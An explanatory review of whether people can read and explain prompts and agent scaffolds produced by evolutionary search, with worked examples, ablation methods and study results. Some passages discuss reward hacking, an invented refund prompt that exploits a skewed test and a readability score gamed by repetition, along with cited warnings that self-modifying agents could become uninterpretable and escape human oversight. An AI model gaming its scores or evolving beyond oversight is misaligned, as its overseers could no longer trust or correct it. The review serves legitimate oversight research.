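# How well people can read and explain prompts and agent code produced by evolutionary search

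## What evolutionary search produces and what an inspector must find out

In evolutionary search, a computer improves a program by making many altered copies, scoring each on a test, and making the next round of copies from those that scored well. Programmers have applied the method to ordinary code for decades, mostly with random changes. In the last few years, researchers have also applied it to AI agents, altering the text and code that steer them. The search can produce an agent that no person wrote and that scores well above the original. The person who decides whether to use that agent, here called the inspector, must first work out what the search has produced.

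An agent has a large language model at its core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. The model handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to direct its behaviour, such as "Summarise this letter in two sentences".

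By itself, a model only turns text into more text. To repair a program or book a flight, it needs surrounding code and prompts that supply the right text, run the tools it calls and determine when to stop. These prompts, tools and control code make up the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up the agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, make the same distinction, count memory as part of the scaffold, and note that "harness" is now a common name for it. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) defines the scaffold as an executable program that coordinates model calls, tracks intermediate state and handles tools, which is probably the plainest definition for a programmer.

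Searches over prompts and scaffolds leave the model unchanged. Some, such as GEPA and Promptbreeder, evolve prompts; others evolve the whole scaffold, including its code. The results can be simple and easy to follow. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a search for scaffolds that solve competition mathematics problems with at most ten calls to the model per problem. The scaffold it found uses seven. Three calls draft solutions, each in the persona of a different expert, three more review the drafts, and the last combines the results into an answer. The scaffold that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved for a coding agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* is harder to follow, because its tool for running commands on the computer had grown to 1,364 lines.

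### The search loop

Each candidate prompt or scaffold in a search is a variant. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe a loop of four steps that existing systems for evolving programs with language models have in common:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks one or more existing variants, with some element of chance and usually a preference for high scores.
2. Mutate it. A mutation is a change that turns a parent into a child. In most current systems a language model reads the parent and writes the change, and it may also combine ideas from two parents.
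3. Score the child. An evaluation program runs the child, usually on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and returns its fitness, the score that decides which variants the system keeps and breeds from.
4. Store it. The child goes into the archive, the stored record of past variants with their scores and parentage, and the loop starts again.

The loop stops when it runs out of time, reaches a target score or has made enough variants.

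Suppose a shop wants a model to identify emails in which customers ask for a refund. The test is a set of 100 emails with known answers. The table shows a one-line prompt over three generations; the prompts and scores are invented.

| Variant | Generation | Parent | Prompt | Score out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | none | Does this customer want a refund? Answer yes or no. | 71 |
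| B | 1 | A | Read the whole email. Does this customer want a refund? Answer yes or no. | 76 |
| C | 1 | A | You are a refunds expert. Does this customer want a refund? Answer yes or no. | 70 |
| D | 2 | B | Read the whole email. Does this customer want money back? Answer yes or no; if unsure, yes. | 84 |
| E | 3 | D | Read the whole email carefully. Does this customer want money back? Answer yes or no; if unsure, yes. | 85 |

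The lineage of E, the chain of parents back to the starting version, runs through D and B to A. C stays in the archive as a side branch, and in many systems it could still become a parent later. The lineage of a successful version can include versions that scored below their parents, so an inspector can't assume that every edit in it was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and the lineage of their best agent includes two such versions.

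The mutations in the table look like edits a colleague might make, which is fairly typical when a language model writes them. Liang and colleagues contrast such deliberate edits with the random perturbations of older evolutionary methods. Token-level search, another family of methods, swaps or deletes single tokens without requiring the result to be normal language, so a winning prompt may be a string that no one would write.

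Deliberate edits do not guarantee a readable result, though, because the score in step 3 measures only success on the test. Selection therefore does not favor a tidy variant over a tangled one with the same score. If a mutation adds one useful line and fifty useless ones, all fifty-one can survive. Over many generations this produces bloat, which is growth in size without a matching gain in what the program does.

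Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification in their own system could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" that hinders human understanding and control. They add that if a benchmark leaves out safety, misaligned behaviour could grow from one generation to the next. These were predictions, but in their runs they found no evidence of harmful behaviour, and the edits mostly improved coding ability. They also point out that a search could reward transparency if the score included it.

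If agents copy themselves and nobody sets the test or chooses the parents, selection could favour whatever survives and spreads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this outcome as a possible point of no return for human oversight. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) agree with their critic that such uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but they disagree with him about how close it is.

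### Meaning, cause and prediction

Legibility is how easily a person can say what a variant does, which parts cause its score, and how it will behave on new inputs. We call these the questions of meaning, cause and prediction. We treat them separately because a person can understand a text without knowing why it works.

Anyone who reads English can understand variant D, which scored eight points higher than its parent B. But D differs from B in two ways, the words "money back" and the instruction to say yes when unsure, so an inspector must still find out which change raised the score.

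Suppose the model is unsure about 20 of the 100 test emails and answered no to all 20 under B. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 emails are refund requests and that the unclear ones have the same mix, so 14 of the 20 are requests. Answering no to all 20 gets 6 right, and answering yes gets 14 right. That difference accounts for the whole gain of eight, so "money back" contributed nothing. Reading the prompt would not reveal this, but an ablation would. In an ablation, the inspector removes or replaces one part of the variant and looks for a change in its behaviour or score. Removing "if unsure, yes" from D drops its score back to 76.

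The shop then uses D on its real mail, where only one email in twenty asks for a refund. Out of 1,000 emails, the model is unsure about 200, and about 10 of those are refund requests. Answering yes to all 200 gets about 190 wrong, whereas answering no would get about 10 wrong. The prompt was clear, but the test contained far too many refund requests. D is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selection alone can keep a sentence that happens to suit a lopsided test.

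Results from real prompts are at least as odd. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports how three instructions scored with PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%, though a reader who knew the first two results would surely expect it to score between them or above both.

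Reading fails here because a prompt has its effect only through the model, and the text does not show how the model will respond. Bengio and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings, and an inspector can understand every word of a prompt without understanding those workings at all.

Long scaffolds are also hard to explain because their parts depend on each other. Lin and colleagues evolved a scaffold whose system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every task) is 79 lines of general working rules. The complete scaffold raised the agent's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. When the researchers put only the evolved system prompt into the original scaffold, the rate fell to 67.4%. That drop is about two tasks and may well be noise, so it isn't good evidence that the prompt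 is harmful. Still, a reader who credited the prompt with the improvement would have picked the only one of the four separately tested components that brought no gain by itself.

### The records an inspector may hold

How much an inspector can find out depends a good deal on which records come with the variant. Someone who downloads a finished agent may have only the final text or code, while someone who ran the search may have the whole archive. In the systems Liang and colleagues describe, the archive can include each variant's code, its scores, the changes from its parent, and the model's reasoning about those changes. The table lists the usual records, with the refund prompt as the example.

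| Record | What it would contain for the refund prompt | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Final text or code | The wording of E | Meaning |
| Diffs (lists of the lines added and deleted between two versions) | From B to D: "money back" replaces "a refund", and "if unsure, yes" appears | Meaning; also narrows down the possible causes |
| Scores | 76 for B, 84 for D | Cause, when read beside the diff |
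| Parentage | A, B, D, E | Cause: which edits E inherited, and in what order |
| Run logs | The model's answer to each of the 100 emails | Meaning (what the variant actually does) and cause |
| The model's stated reason for each edit | "Customers often avoid the word refund" | Meaning (what the edit was for); a lead on cause, to be tested |

The last row shows how a sensible explanation can attribute an edit's effect to the wrong words, here "money back", when a different part of the edit causes it.

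A diff is often the quickest way to start understanding a long scaffold. *Self-Harness* (2026) prints one in which the agent's opening instruction changes. The old line told the agent to inspect its workspace and identify "the smallest relevant edit surface"; the new line tells it to identify "the task's required output artifact", meaning the file it has to deliver. A reader can understand this change quickly, but it is one of three edits in the final scaffold, and reading them doesn't show how much each contributed to the final score.

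Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, studied a search in which the editing model was given little more than the current scaffold and its test results. They argue that such a model cannot reliably connect a change in score to earlier edits. On a set of shopping tasks, 41.8% of its edits repeated a kind of edit already present elsewhere in the tree of variants. They added a short record of each step in the lineage: what changed, which functions were added or removed, how the score moved, which kinds of error became more or less common, and how the agent's behaviour differed. With this record, the best agent got 64.4% of travel-planning cases fully right, against 56.3% for the best rival search on the same budget. Some of that gain came from a second new feature, edits aimed at particular errors, so the figure does not isolate the value of the record. A human inspector who has only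 the final scaffold also lacks the information in this record.

An inspector who has every diff and score can still miss problems by reviewing edits one at a time. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written manifest for each edit it accepts, archives rejected edits with reasons, and refuses any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. In one run, five consecutive edits of the same type passed that check. After the sixth, performance fell by 14.0%. No single edit had broken the rule, but small side effects had accumulated below the threshold the check could detect. The inspector therefore also needs a record of parentage, to compare a variant with an ancestor several steps back as well as with its immediate parent.

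The stated reasons are the most appealing record to read because they are already in plain language. Liang and colleagues asked eight engineers and researchers to explore a finished search of 50 programs, and they consistently reported that code and scores did not convey the strategy behind a program. Two who came across the model's short descriptions of its edits called them the most helpful information on the screen.

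These explanations are weaker evidence of what the edits do. Lin and colleagues had the editing model predict, with each round of edits, which tasks the edits would fix and which they might break, then checked the predictions against the results. Of the tasks it predicted would be fixed, 33.7% did start to succeed, and these made up 51.4% of all the tasks that did, roughly five times what random guessing would achieve. For breakages, both figures were about 11%, only twice the rate of guessing. An inspector can therefore give some weight to the improvements the model predicts, but very little to the fact that it did not predict harm.

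All of these records describe behaviour only on the test that the search used, so an inspector who wants to predict how a variant will behave elsewhere has to run it on another test. Zhang and colleagues took an agent evolved on one coding benchmark and tested it on another, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2%. Lin and colleagues tested their evolved scaffold on a second benchmark of 500 software repairs. It used 12% fewer tokens than the starting scaffold but completed only two more repairs (75.6% against 75.2%).

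## Which search methods write readable prompts

The readability of an evolved prompt depends mostly on the mutation step. Token-level search often produces gibberish, whereas a language model that rewrites the whole prompt nearly always produces sentences. Some of the unreadable prompts still score better than any that people had written.

### Swapping tokens

*AutoPrompt* (2020) is an early token-level search for BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. It adds a few placeholder tokens to the input and improves them step by step. For each placeholder, it computes a gradient to estimate how changing the token would affect the model's error, and uses that estimate to shortlist replacements. It then scores the shortlist on a separate batch of examples, keeps the best token and repeats. The gradient makes this faster than blind mutation, but the loop is otherwise much like that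 of an evolutionary search.

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) quotes a typical prompt produced by token-level search, "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", which is used to sort news articles by topic. A reader can't tell what it means or why it works.

Such strings can also imitate ordinary prompts closely, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed. They took a plain prompt p\*, had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to it, and then searched for another prompt p that made the same responses as likely as possible. To compare the effects of the two prompts they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

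d(p\*, p) = average of [ log P(response | p\*) − log P(response | p) ]

The average is over responses that the model writes to p\*. The divergence is zero when the model responds to both prompts in the same way, and it grows as p makes the responses to p\* less likely.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 read the same 100 responses and guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which is clear English but had a divergence of 16.3. The comparison slightly favours the search, which was minimising divergence while GPT-4 was only guessing the prompt. Still, the garbled string is the better substitute for the original, even though a reader can learn only the topic from it.

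Garbled strings of this kind can also work on models other than the one the search ran on. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of the strings they had found on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. Gemini Pro faithfully answered the original, plain request for 75 of the 100 strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Models from different companies therefore share much of whatever makes the strings work.

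### Deleting tokens

PromptQuine, a genetic algorithm by Wang, Hu and Bing, starts with identical copies of a readable prompt that contains a few solved examples. Each mutation deletes one to four tokens at random. The system scores the offspring on a small sample, picks parents through small tournaments, and lets only new offspring compete for places in the next generation. At the end, it ranks the best prompts again on a larger set of held-out examples.

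PromptQuine only deletes tokens from the starting prompt and keeps the rest in their original order, so a reader can see every change the search made by diffing the final prompt against the original.

To introduce the idea, Wang and colleagues compare three instructions for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on the arithmetic problems of a benchmark called MultiArith:

| Instruction | Words | Problems solved |
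|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step | 5 | 78.7% |
| Let's work this out step by step to be sure we have the right answer | 15 | 81.5% |
| Let's work out step by step sure we right answer | 10 | 86.7% |

The third instruction is the second without "this", "to be" and "have the". It is clipped, but its meaning is still clear. Deleting those five words gained 5.2 points, nearly twice the 2.8-point difference between the two grammatical phrases, and nothing in the wording explains why. A person could hardly have picked these words in advance. There are 32,768 ways to keep or drop the words of a 15-word phrase, and Wang and colleagues found that neither existing methods for scoring token importance nor intuition about word meaning could reliably guide the pruning.

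On six classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PromptQuine raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5% while removing about half of the prompt. Promptbreeder, the best of the other methods compared, produces prompts in ordinary language and reached 75.8%. The more readable method was only 1.7 points less accurate, but results from one small model are weak evidence for how large the gap is in general.

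The accuracy of pruned prompts is also hard to predict. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the layout of the starting examples. The layouts differed only in details like separators, spacing and signal words, which most readers would skip.

### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

In Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), *Promptbreeder*, a language model writes the mutations. The system holds a population of task-prompts, which direct the model on the task, and pairs them with mutation-prompts, which contain instructions for rewriting. One of the mutation-prompts runs, in part, "Say that instruction again in another way." If P is a task-prompt and M its mutation-prompt, the child is

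P′ = LLM(M + P)

where the plus sign means joining the texts and LLM(…) is whatever the language model writes next. The mutation-prompts evolve as well, through a fixed instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

In each step the system draws two members of the population, scores them on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. To explain why a task-prompt changed, a reader also needs to see the mutation-prompt used at that step, which has its own lineage.

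Most of the evolved prompts are in plain language. One prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reads like the instructions on the cover of an exam paper. It begins "Show all your working" and then asks for correct notation, full sentences and neat working. Its points are numbered III, IV and V, with no I or II, presumably because the model was continuing a list that a later mutation cut short.

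The prompt that scored best without worked examples was a single word, "SOLUTION". With it, PaLM 2-L solved 83.9% of the problems, compared with 80.2% with an earlier machine-written favourite, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Having a language model write the mutations therefore makes readable text likely but doesn't guarantee that the text explains why it works. "SOLUTION" may work because it resembles the heading above a worked answer in a textbook, but readers can't check this from the prompt alone.

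GEPA goes further towards explanation, because its mutations are meant to record lessons. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. For each validation task, find the prompts in the pool that hold the best score on that task. Discard any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere. Pick a parent at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on many tasks.
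2. Run the parent on a few training tasks and save the text of each run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any remarks from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Give this text and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went right or wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revision does better on the same few tasks, add it to the pool with a note of its parent and score it on the whole validation set.

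Step 1 keeps prompts that are good at something unusual, even when their average score is mediocre. The results are readable because in step 3 the model writes a rule to prevent a failure it has just seen.

Agrawal and colleagues print an example from a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search is one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version has several sections with headings. One rule is "Infer what broader or related entities/concepts might provide the crucial missing information." Another part gives the example of searching for a whole region when the question is about that region but the first document covers a small parish.

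This is the only prompt in the comparison that could teach a newcomer the task. It repeats the instruction to look for what the first search missed at least four times, in slightly different words. A reader can tell what the prompt asks for, but not which of its many rules contributed to the score or whether half of them could be removed. Because the rules are explicit, it is easier to spot one that exploits the scoring or contains an answer from the test.

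Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a method that retrains the model itself, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs, so readability did not obviously hurt its performance. Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, both from 2025. Models that can diagnose their own failures in writing probably benefit more from this kind of search than 2020 models would have.

### Readable text with no explanation

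In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three models optimise their own prompts for GSM8K. The best-known result came from Llama2-70B, whose prompt asked the model to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly" and required the answer to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". The prompt is easy to read but has nothing to do with school arithmetic. Battle and Gollapudi suggested, perhaps half-jokingly, that an affinity for Star Trek improves the model's mathematical reasoning.

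The reported figures also fit a more mundane explanation, which is that the prompt may have no advantage beyond the questions used to optimise it. It got 66% on the 50 questions that the optimiser used and 52% on 50 others. With no system message, the model got 60% on those others. That difference is only four questions, so it doesn't show that the prompt was harmful, but there is no sign of a benefit on new questions either. Anyone inspecting a prompt like this should check that it helps before trying to explain why.

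These quirks come from old models. Fernando and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, Battle and Gollapudi used models from 2023, and the newest models in the PromptQuine experiments date from 2024. These results don't show whether a model from 2025 or 2026 would respond the same way to "SOLUTION" or to the captain's log.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent but indirect test in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3, a Google model from 2025, on film reviews. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to elicit positive or negative reviews, and looked for the prompt that made real reviews of each kind most likely. The best prompt's sentiment did not always match that of the reviews. The mismatch between a prompt's meaning and its effect is therefore not confined to the oldest models, though the experiment used only fluent prompts and did not test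 garbled strings.

### Why odd text wins

The simplest reason that searches produce unreadable prompts is that there are far more of them than readable ones. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and only a minute share of them are in English or any other language. If many different strings can produce the target output, most of them will be gibberish, and a search with no preference for language will usually find one of those. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *BayesPrompt*, calling the task "ill-posed" because the goal of making a given answer likely does not by itself pick out a sensible prompt.

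Fixed length adds to the problem. Many token-level searches set the number of tokens in advance, so if five words would do and there are ten slots, the search still has to fill the other five. But the strange tokens may not be just padding. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens and found that their garbled prompts generally depended on each token more than the plain prompts did, which suggests that a reader usually can't skip the strange tokens and concentrate on the recognisable words.

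Even if every prompt were readable, there would still be a deeper reason why prompts are hard to explain. Wenliang and colleagues removed language altogether and studied programs that predict coin flips. They could calculate exactly how an ideal predictor would behave, and they could find the best prompt by trying every sequence of up to 15 flips.

Suppose that a predictor has learned from two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task is to make it predict flips of the 70% coin, and the prompt is a short run of flips for it to read first. The obvious choice is a run that looks like the task, with about 70% heads. The best choice is all heads. The prompt matters only as evidence about which coin is in use, and after h heads and t tails the predictor's confidence in the 70% coin is

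w = 1 / (1 + (0.2/0.7)ʰ × (0.8/0.3)ᵗ)

Three heads and two tails give a confidence of 86%. Four heads and one tail give 98.3%, and five heads give 99.8%. The 70% coin lands tails fairly often, but the other coin does so more often, so each tail weakens the evidence.

A person who found "heads, heads, heads, heads, heads" at the end of a search would reasonably but wrongly read it as a request for a coin that always lands heads. Studying the prompt would not correct the mistake, because the explanation lies in the training data. When the predictor had instead learned from coins of every bias in equal numbers, the best prompts resembled the task if the prompts and the sequences to predict were long enough. For a commercial language model, hardly anyone outside the company knows the training data well enough to reason this way.

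Worked examples had the same problem. In another experiment, a predictor trained on players of every skill level had to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The prompt was a record of earlier play, meant to make the predictor play like the best of those players. The predictor earned less reward when prompted with expert play than with the best prompts found by the exhaustive search. In those prompts, the player hardly explored and mostly chose the better machine, which looks like poor play to anyone who knows the game.

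Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge that coin flips are a drastic simplification of language, and I would not expect the formula to carry over to a chatbot. But their predictor was ideal and its best prompt was still misleading, so odd prompts can't be only a symptom of badly trained models.

The experiments also showed that the winning prompt depends partly on luck, so an inspector trying to explain why a search chose one wording over another may be trying to explain noise. Many prompts scored almost as well as the best one, and a new sample of test data often produced a different winner. In the film review experiment, a search with 250 reviews rarely found the prompt that was best on the full data, and a search needed about 1,700 reviews to find it half the time.

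### What it costs to demand readable text

A search can reward readability only if the score includes a number for it. The usual choice is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of L tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity.

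*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added perplexity to the reward of RLPrompt, a token-level search that trains a small network to write prompts. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| What the reward counted | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and a little perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
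| Perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

Giving up ten points of accuracy did not make the prompt easier to understand, and accuracy in the last row is no better than chance. With 15 tokens available, the search produced "Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager", and so on. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity without adding meaning. This is a small case of reward hacking, with readability as the target. The models were GPT-2 and a smaller relative. A stronger model might measure fluency better, but perplexity would still measure how predictable text is, not whether it explains anything.

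When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text, their prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original prompt's effect in 70 of 100 cases. Banning about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in an English corpus removed many special characters with no significant change in how well the prompts worked. The resulting prompts were still mostly unintelligible.

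Nando Tezoh and colleagues kept the idea of favouring probable text and changed the way of searching. Given an answer a, they look for a question q that would lead a model to it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each question in the light of the answer, known as the posterior:

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

P(a | q) is how likely the model is to produce the answer a given the question q. P(q) is how likely the question is as text, which perplexity also measures. Earlier searches often maximised only P(a | q), which gibberish can make very large.

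BayesPrompt does not hunt for the single highest value. It draws samples from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two and then decides whether to keep the change. It accepts the new question q′ with probability

min( 1, [P(a | q′) P(q′) Q(q | q′)] / [P(a | q) P(q) Q(q′ | q)] )

where Q(q′ | q) is the chance of proposing q′ from q. The method accepts some changes for the worse, which helps it to escape dead ends. It also starts from a sensible draft, because a second model, which learned to write backwards from answers to questions, supplies the first version.

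The test used 371 question-and-answer pairs and a model with one billion parameters. For the answer "Roger Federer", a search without the P(q) term produced a jumble that starts "lengULK", while BayesPrompt produced a question about who won an award for the world's best men's tennis player in 2018. A language model compared the questions written by four methods and judged BayesPrompt's the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. BayesPrompt's grammar scores clustered between 0.9 and 1.0, while those of the other methods peaked between 0.4 and 0.5. However, its questions gave the right answer a slightly lower probability than the true questions did.

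That victory is less decisive than it looks, because the rivals in the judged comparison started from random tokens while BayesPrompt started from a sensible draft. Given the same start, a rival that also used the P(q) term came broadly close on both fluency and probability of the answer, so the draft probably accounts for much of the gain. The judge's instructions also counted naturalness as part of plausibility. Fluent prompts were not always faithful, either. For an answer about the alliances of the First World War, BayesPrompt produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model's output was "France".

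The method also solves a different problem from the inspector's, because it reconstructs a question from a known answer instead of searching for a high benchmark score. A benchmark score could replace P(a | q), but the sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposals, and that rate would be hard to sustain in a search that has to run a benchmark for each proposal.

When a language model writes the mutations, the prompts are usually fluent but tend to be long and sprawling, so limiting the form of the edits works better than enforcing fluency. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) capped the number of words that could change in each step and lowered the cap as the search went on. With GPT-4 rewriting prompts for GPT-3.5, the average score rose from 66.4% without a cap to 67.8% with it, and other pairs of models showed similar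 gains. They did not measure readability, but small edits make short diffs, so the cap may make changes easier to read without lowering scores.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) fixes the structure of the whole prompt and puts a person in charge of its evolution. Each prompt filters online comments and contains an overall description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to leave alone, and four examples. The system groups the filter's mistakes by their apparent cause, and a language model may then propose only adding or editing an item in either list. The user picks which mistakes matter, can correct the model's account of them, and chooses among the proposed edits.

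Sixteen social media users each used both this method and ProTeGi, an automatic method that rewrites prompts freely, and compared them. Each participant chose one of two topics, political hate speech or food culture, and labelled 200 comments, 100 of which were used only for the final test. Each method then made three rounds of changes to the same starting filter.

Participants rated Promptimizer's changes as significantly easier to understand than ProTeGi's. One complained of the "huge block of text" that ProTeGi had produced. The ratings did not differ significantly before the three rounds, when both methods' prompts were still short, which fits the view that free rewriting becomes hard to follow as edits accumulate. On the final test, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 63.8% for Promptimizer and 63.0% for ProTeGi.

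The structure made Promptimizer's filters less effective at first. Its initial filters caught 51% of the comments users wanted to catch, against 62% for ProTeGi's, and the gap closed only after the three rounds. The larger drawback was the effort required of users. All sixteen preferred Promptimizer for revising their filters, but they also found it fairly demanding, and a person who has to approve each edit could not keep up with a search that makes thousands of variants.

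It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the text itself. Participants had steered one prompt and received the other, so they may have found the first easier to understand because they remembered making it. Someone inspecting a finished prompt would not have that memory. The study asked participants how well they understood the changes but did not test whether they could predict what a filter would do with a new comment. There is some reason to doubt that they could, because they also rated Promptimizer's revisions as more effective, although the test scores showed no such difference.

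## Finding which words in an evolved prompt matter

Someone who can't read an evolved prompt can still find out which tokens the output depends on by ablating them one at a time. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) did this with gibberish prompts and found four types of token.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

The procedure is simplest when the prompt makes a model write one particular sentence:

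1. Set the model to choose its most likely next token every time, so that the same prompt always gives the same output. Run the prompt and save the output.
2. Delete one token, run the shortened prompt, then put the token back. Do this for every token. If any shortened prompt still gives the saved output, keep it and start another round. Stop when every deletion changes the output.
3. In the prompt that remains, replace one token with each of 10,000 common tokens in turn, and count the replacements that leave the output unchanged. Repeat for the other tokens.
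4. Sort the tokens into the four types in the table below.

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran these steps on ten-token prompts for the open model Pythia-6.9B. One prompt made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." It consisted of "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat", an unprintable character, "embry" and an opening quotation mark. Step 2 removed half of it, leaving "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the quotation mark. The word "critics" fits a film review, and a model will naturally write a quotation after an opening quotation mark.

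Step 3 is easier to see in another of their prompts, "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", from which step 2 had removed nothing. This prompt produced ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing "Several" with "Accordingly" left the output unchanged, while replacing "feather" with "bands" changed "bird" to "band".

| Type | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it | Example |
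|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | None | Not tested | "184" in the film prompt |
| Filler | Output changes | Many unrelated tokens work just as well | Probably "Several" in the bird prompt |
| Keyword | Output changes | Only a few tokens work, usually with a related meaning | "Ireland", which "Irish" could replace |
| Final token | Output nearly always changes | Almost nothing else works | The quotation mark in the film prompt |

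Of 208 such prompts, 73.2% could lose at least one token, and these lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. About a fifth of all the tokens therefore had no effect and were probably padding to reach the fixed length. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of those that remained.

The last token could almost never be removed. A model generates text by continuing its prompt, and the step from the prompt's last token to the output's first token usually looked like ordinary language. By contrast, most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occurred in the training data.

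Among the surviving tokens, 76.4% had at least one working substitute. Half had 15 or fewer substitutes, but the average was 303 because some filler tokens had a huge number. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the output almost completely, even with the last token left in place, so a list of the keywords does not fully explain what such a prompt does.

Knowing the keywords helps a little in predicting how an edit will change the output. In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the city's location in the output from Arizona to Canada. Rakotonirina and colleagues collected the replacements that changed exactly one word of the output, and automatically compared the new token's meaning with those of the old and new output words. The new token was closer to the new output word in 59% of cases, which is not much better than chance.

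The number of removable tokens varies between models. In the five other models tested, the share of prompts with at least one removable token ranged from 86% for Pythia-12B down to 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct. OLMo-7B-Instruct was the only one of the six trained to follow instructions, as the models in most agents are, and its prompts lost only 0.4 tokens on average. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, but it suggests that gibberish prompts evolved for modern assistants may contain fewer tokens that an inspector can remove.

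These tests also take a lot of computation. For a ten-token prompt, deletion takes at most 54 runs, but replacement can take 100,000. For Pythia-1.4B, finding the prompts took about 600 hours of GPU time, and the deletion, replacement and shuffling tests took about 1,500. Deletion alone could need half a million runs for a prompt of a thousand tokens, and if the aim is to preserve a benchmark score, each run has to include the whole benchmark. With long prompts it makes more sense to delete whole sentences or rules, as the automatic shortening of GEPA prompts does (covered in a later section).

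### Whether people can pick out the important tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested whether people could find the important tokens by eye. They labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant for the output and compared the labels with the replacement results. Tokens labelled important had a median of 2 working substitutes. For tokens labelled unimportant, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but its detailed results give 35. The second figure is probably right, because 15 is also the median for all tokens. Both figures are well above 2, so the labels did help identify which tokens were harder to replace.

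The test conditions favoured the annotators, though. They were the paper's four authors, who knew these prompts better than any inspector would, and they saw the output before labelling. One prompt read "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and the model continued "to sell it to pay off her debts." Anyone who sees the two together will pick out "creditors", and they will be right, since replacing that word with a pair of brackets made the model write about taking a break and going for a walk. But this doesn't show that a reader could have predicted the debts from the prompt alone. Even with the output in view, all four annotators agreed on only 63% of a sample of 50 tokens, compared with the roughly 13% expected if each had labelled by tossing a coin.

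The target was also a single sentence, whereas an evolved prompt usually has to raise a score across hundreds of questions. A token that has no effect on one question may matter for another. In an agent, the question normally comes after the prompt, so the prompt's last token is no longer the last token the model reads and probably loses some of its unusual influence.

The words that matter are not obviously easier to find in readable prompts. The earlier PromptQuine experiments found that neither attribution methods nor intuition reliably identifies which tokens to delete. *DiffuMask* (2026) adds that a word's grammatical class is little help. In a small sample of prompts, the words that an automatic pruner removed had nearly the same mix of nouns, verbs and other classes as the original prompts.

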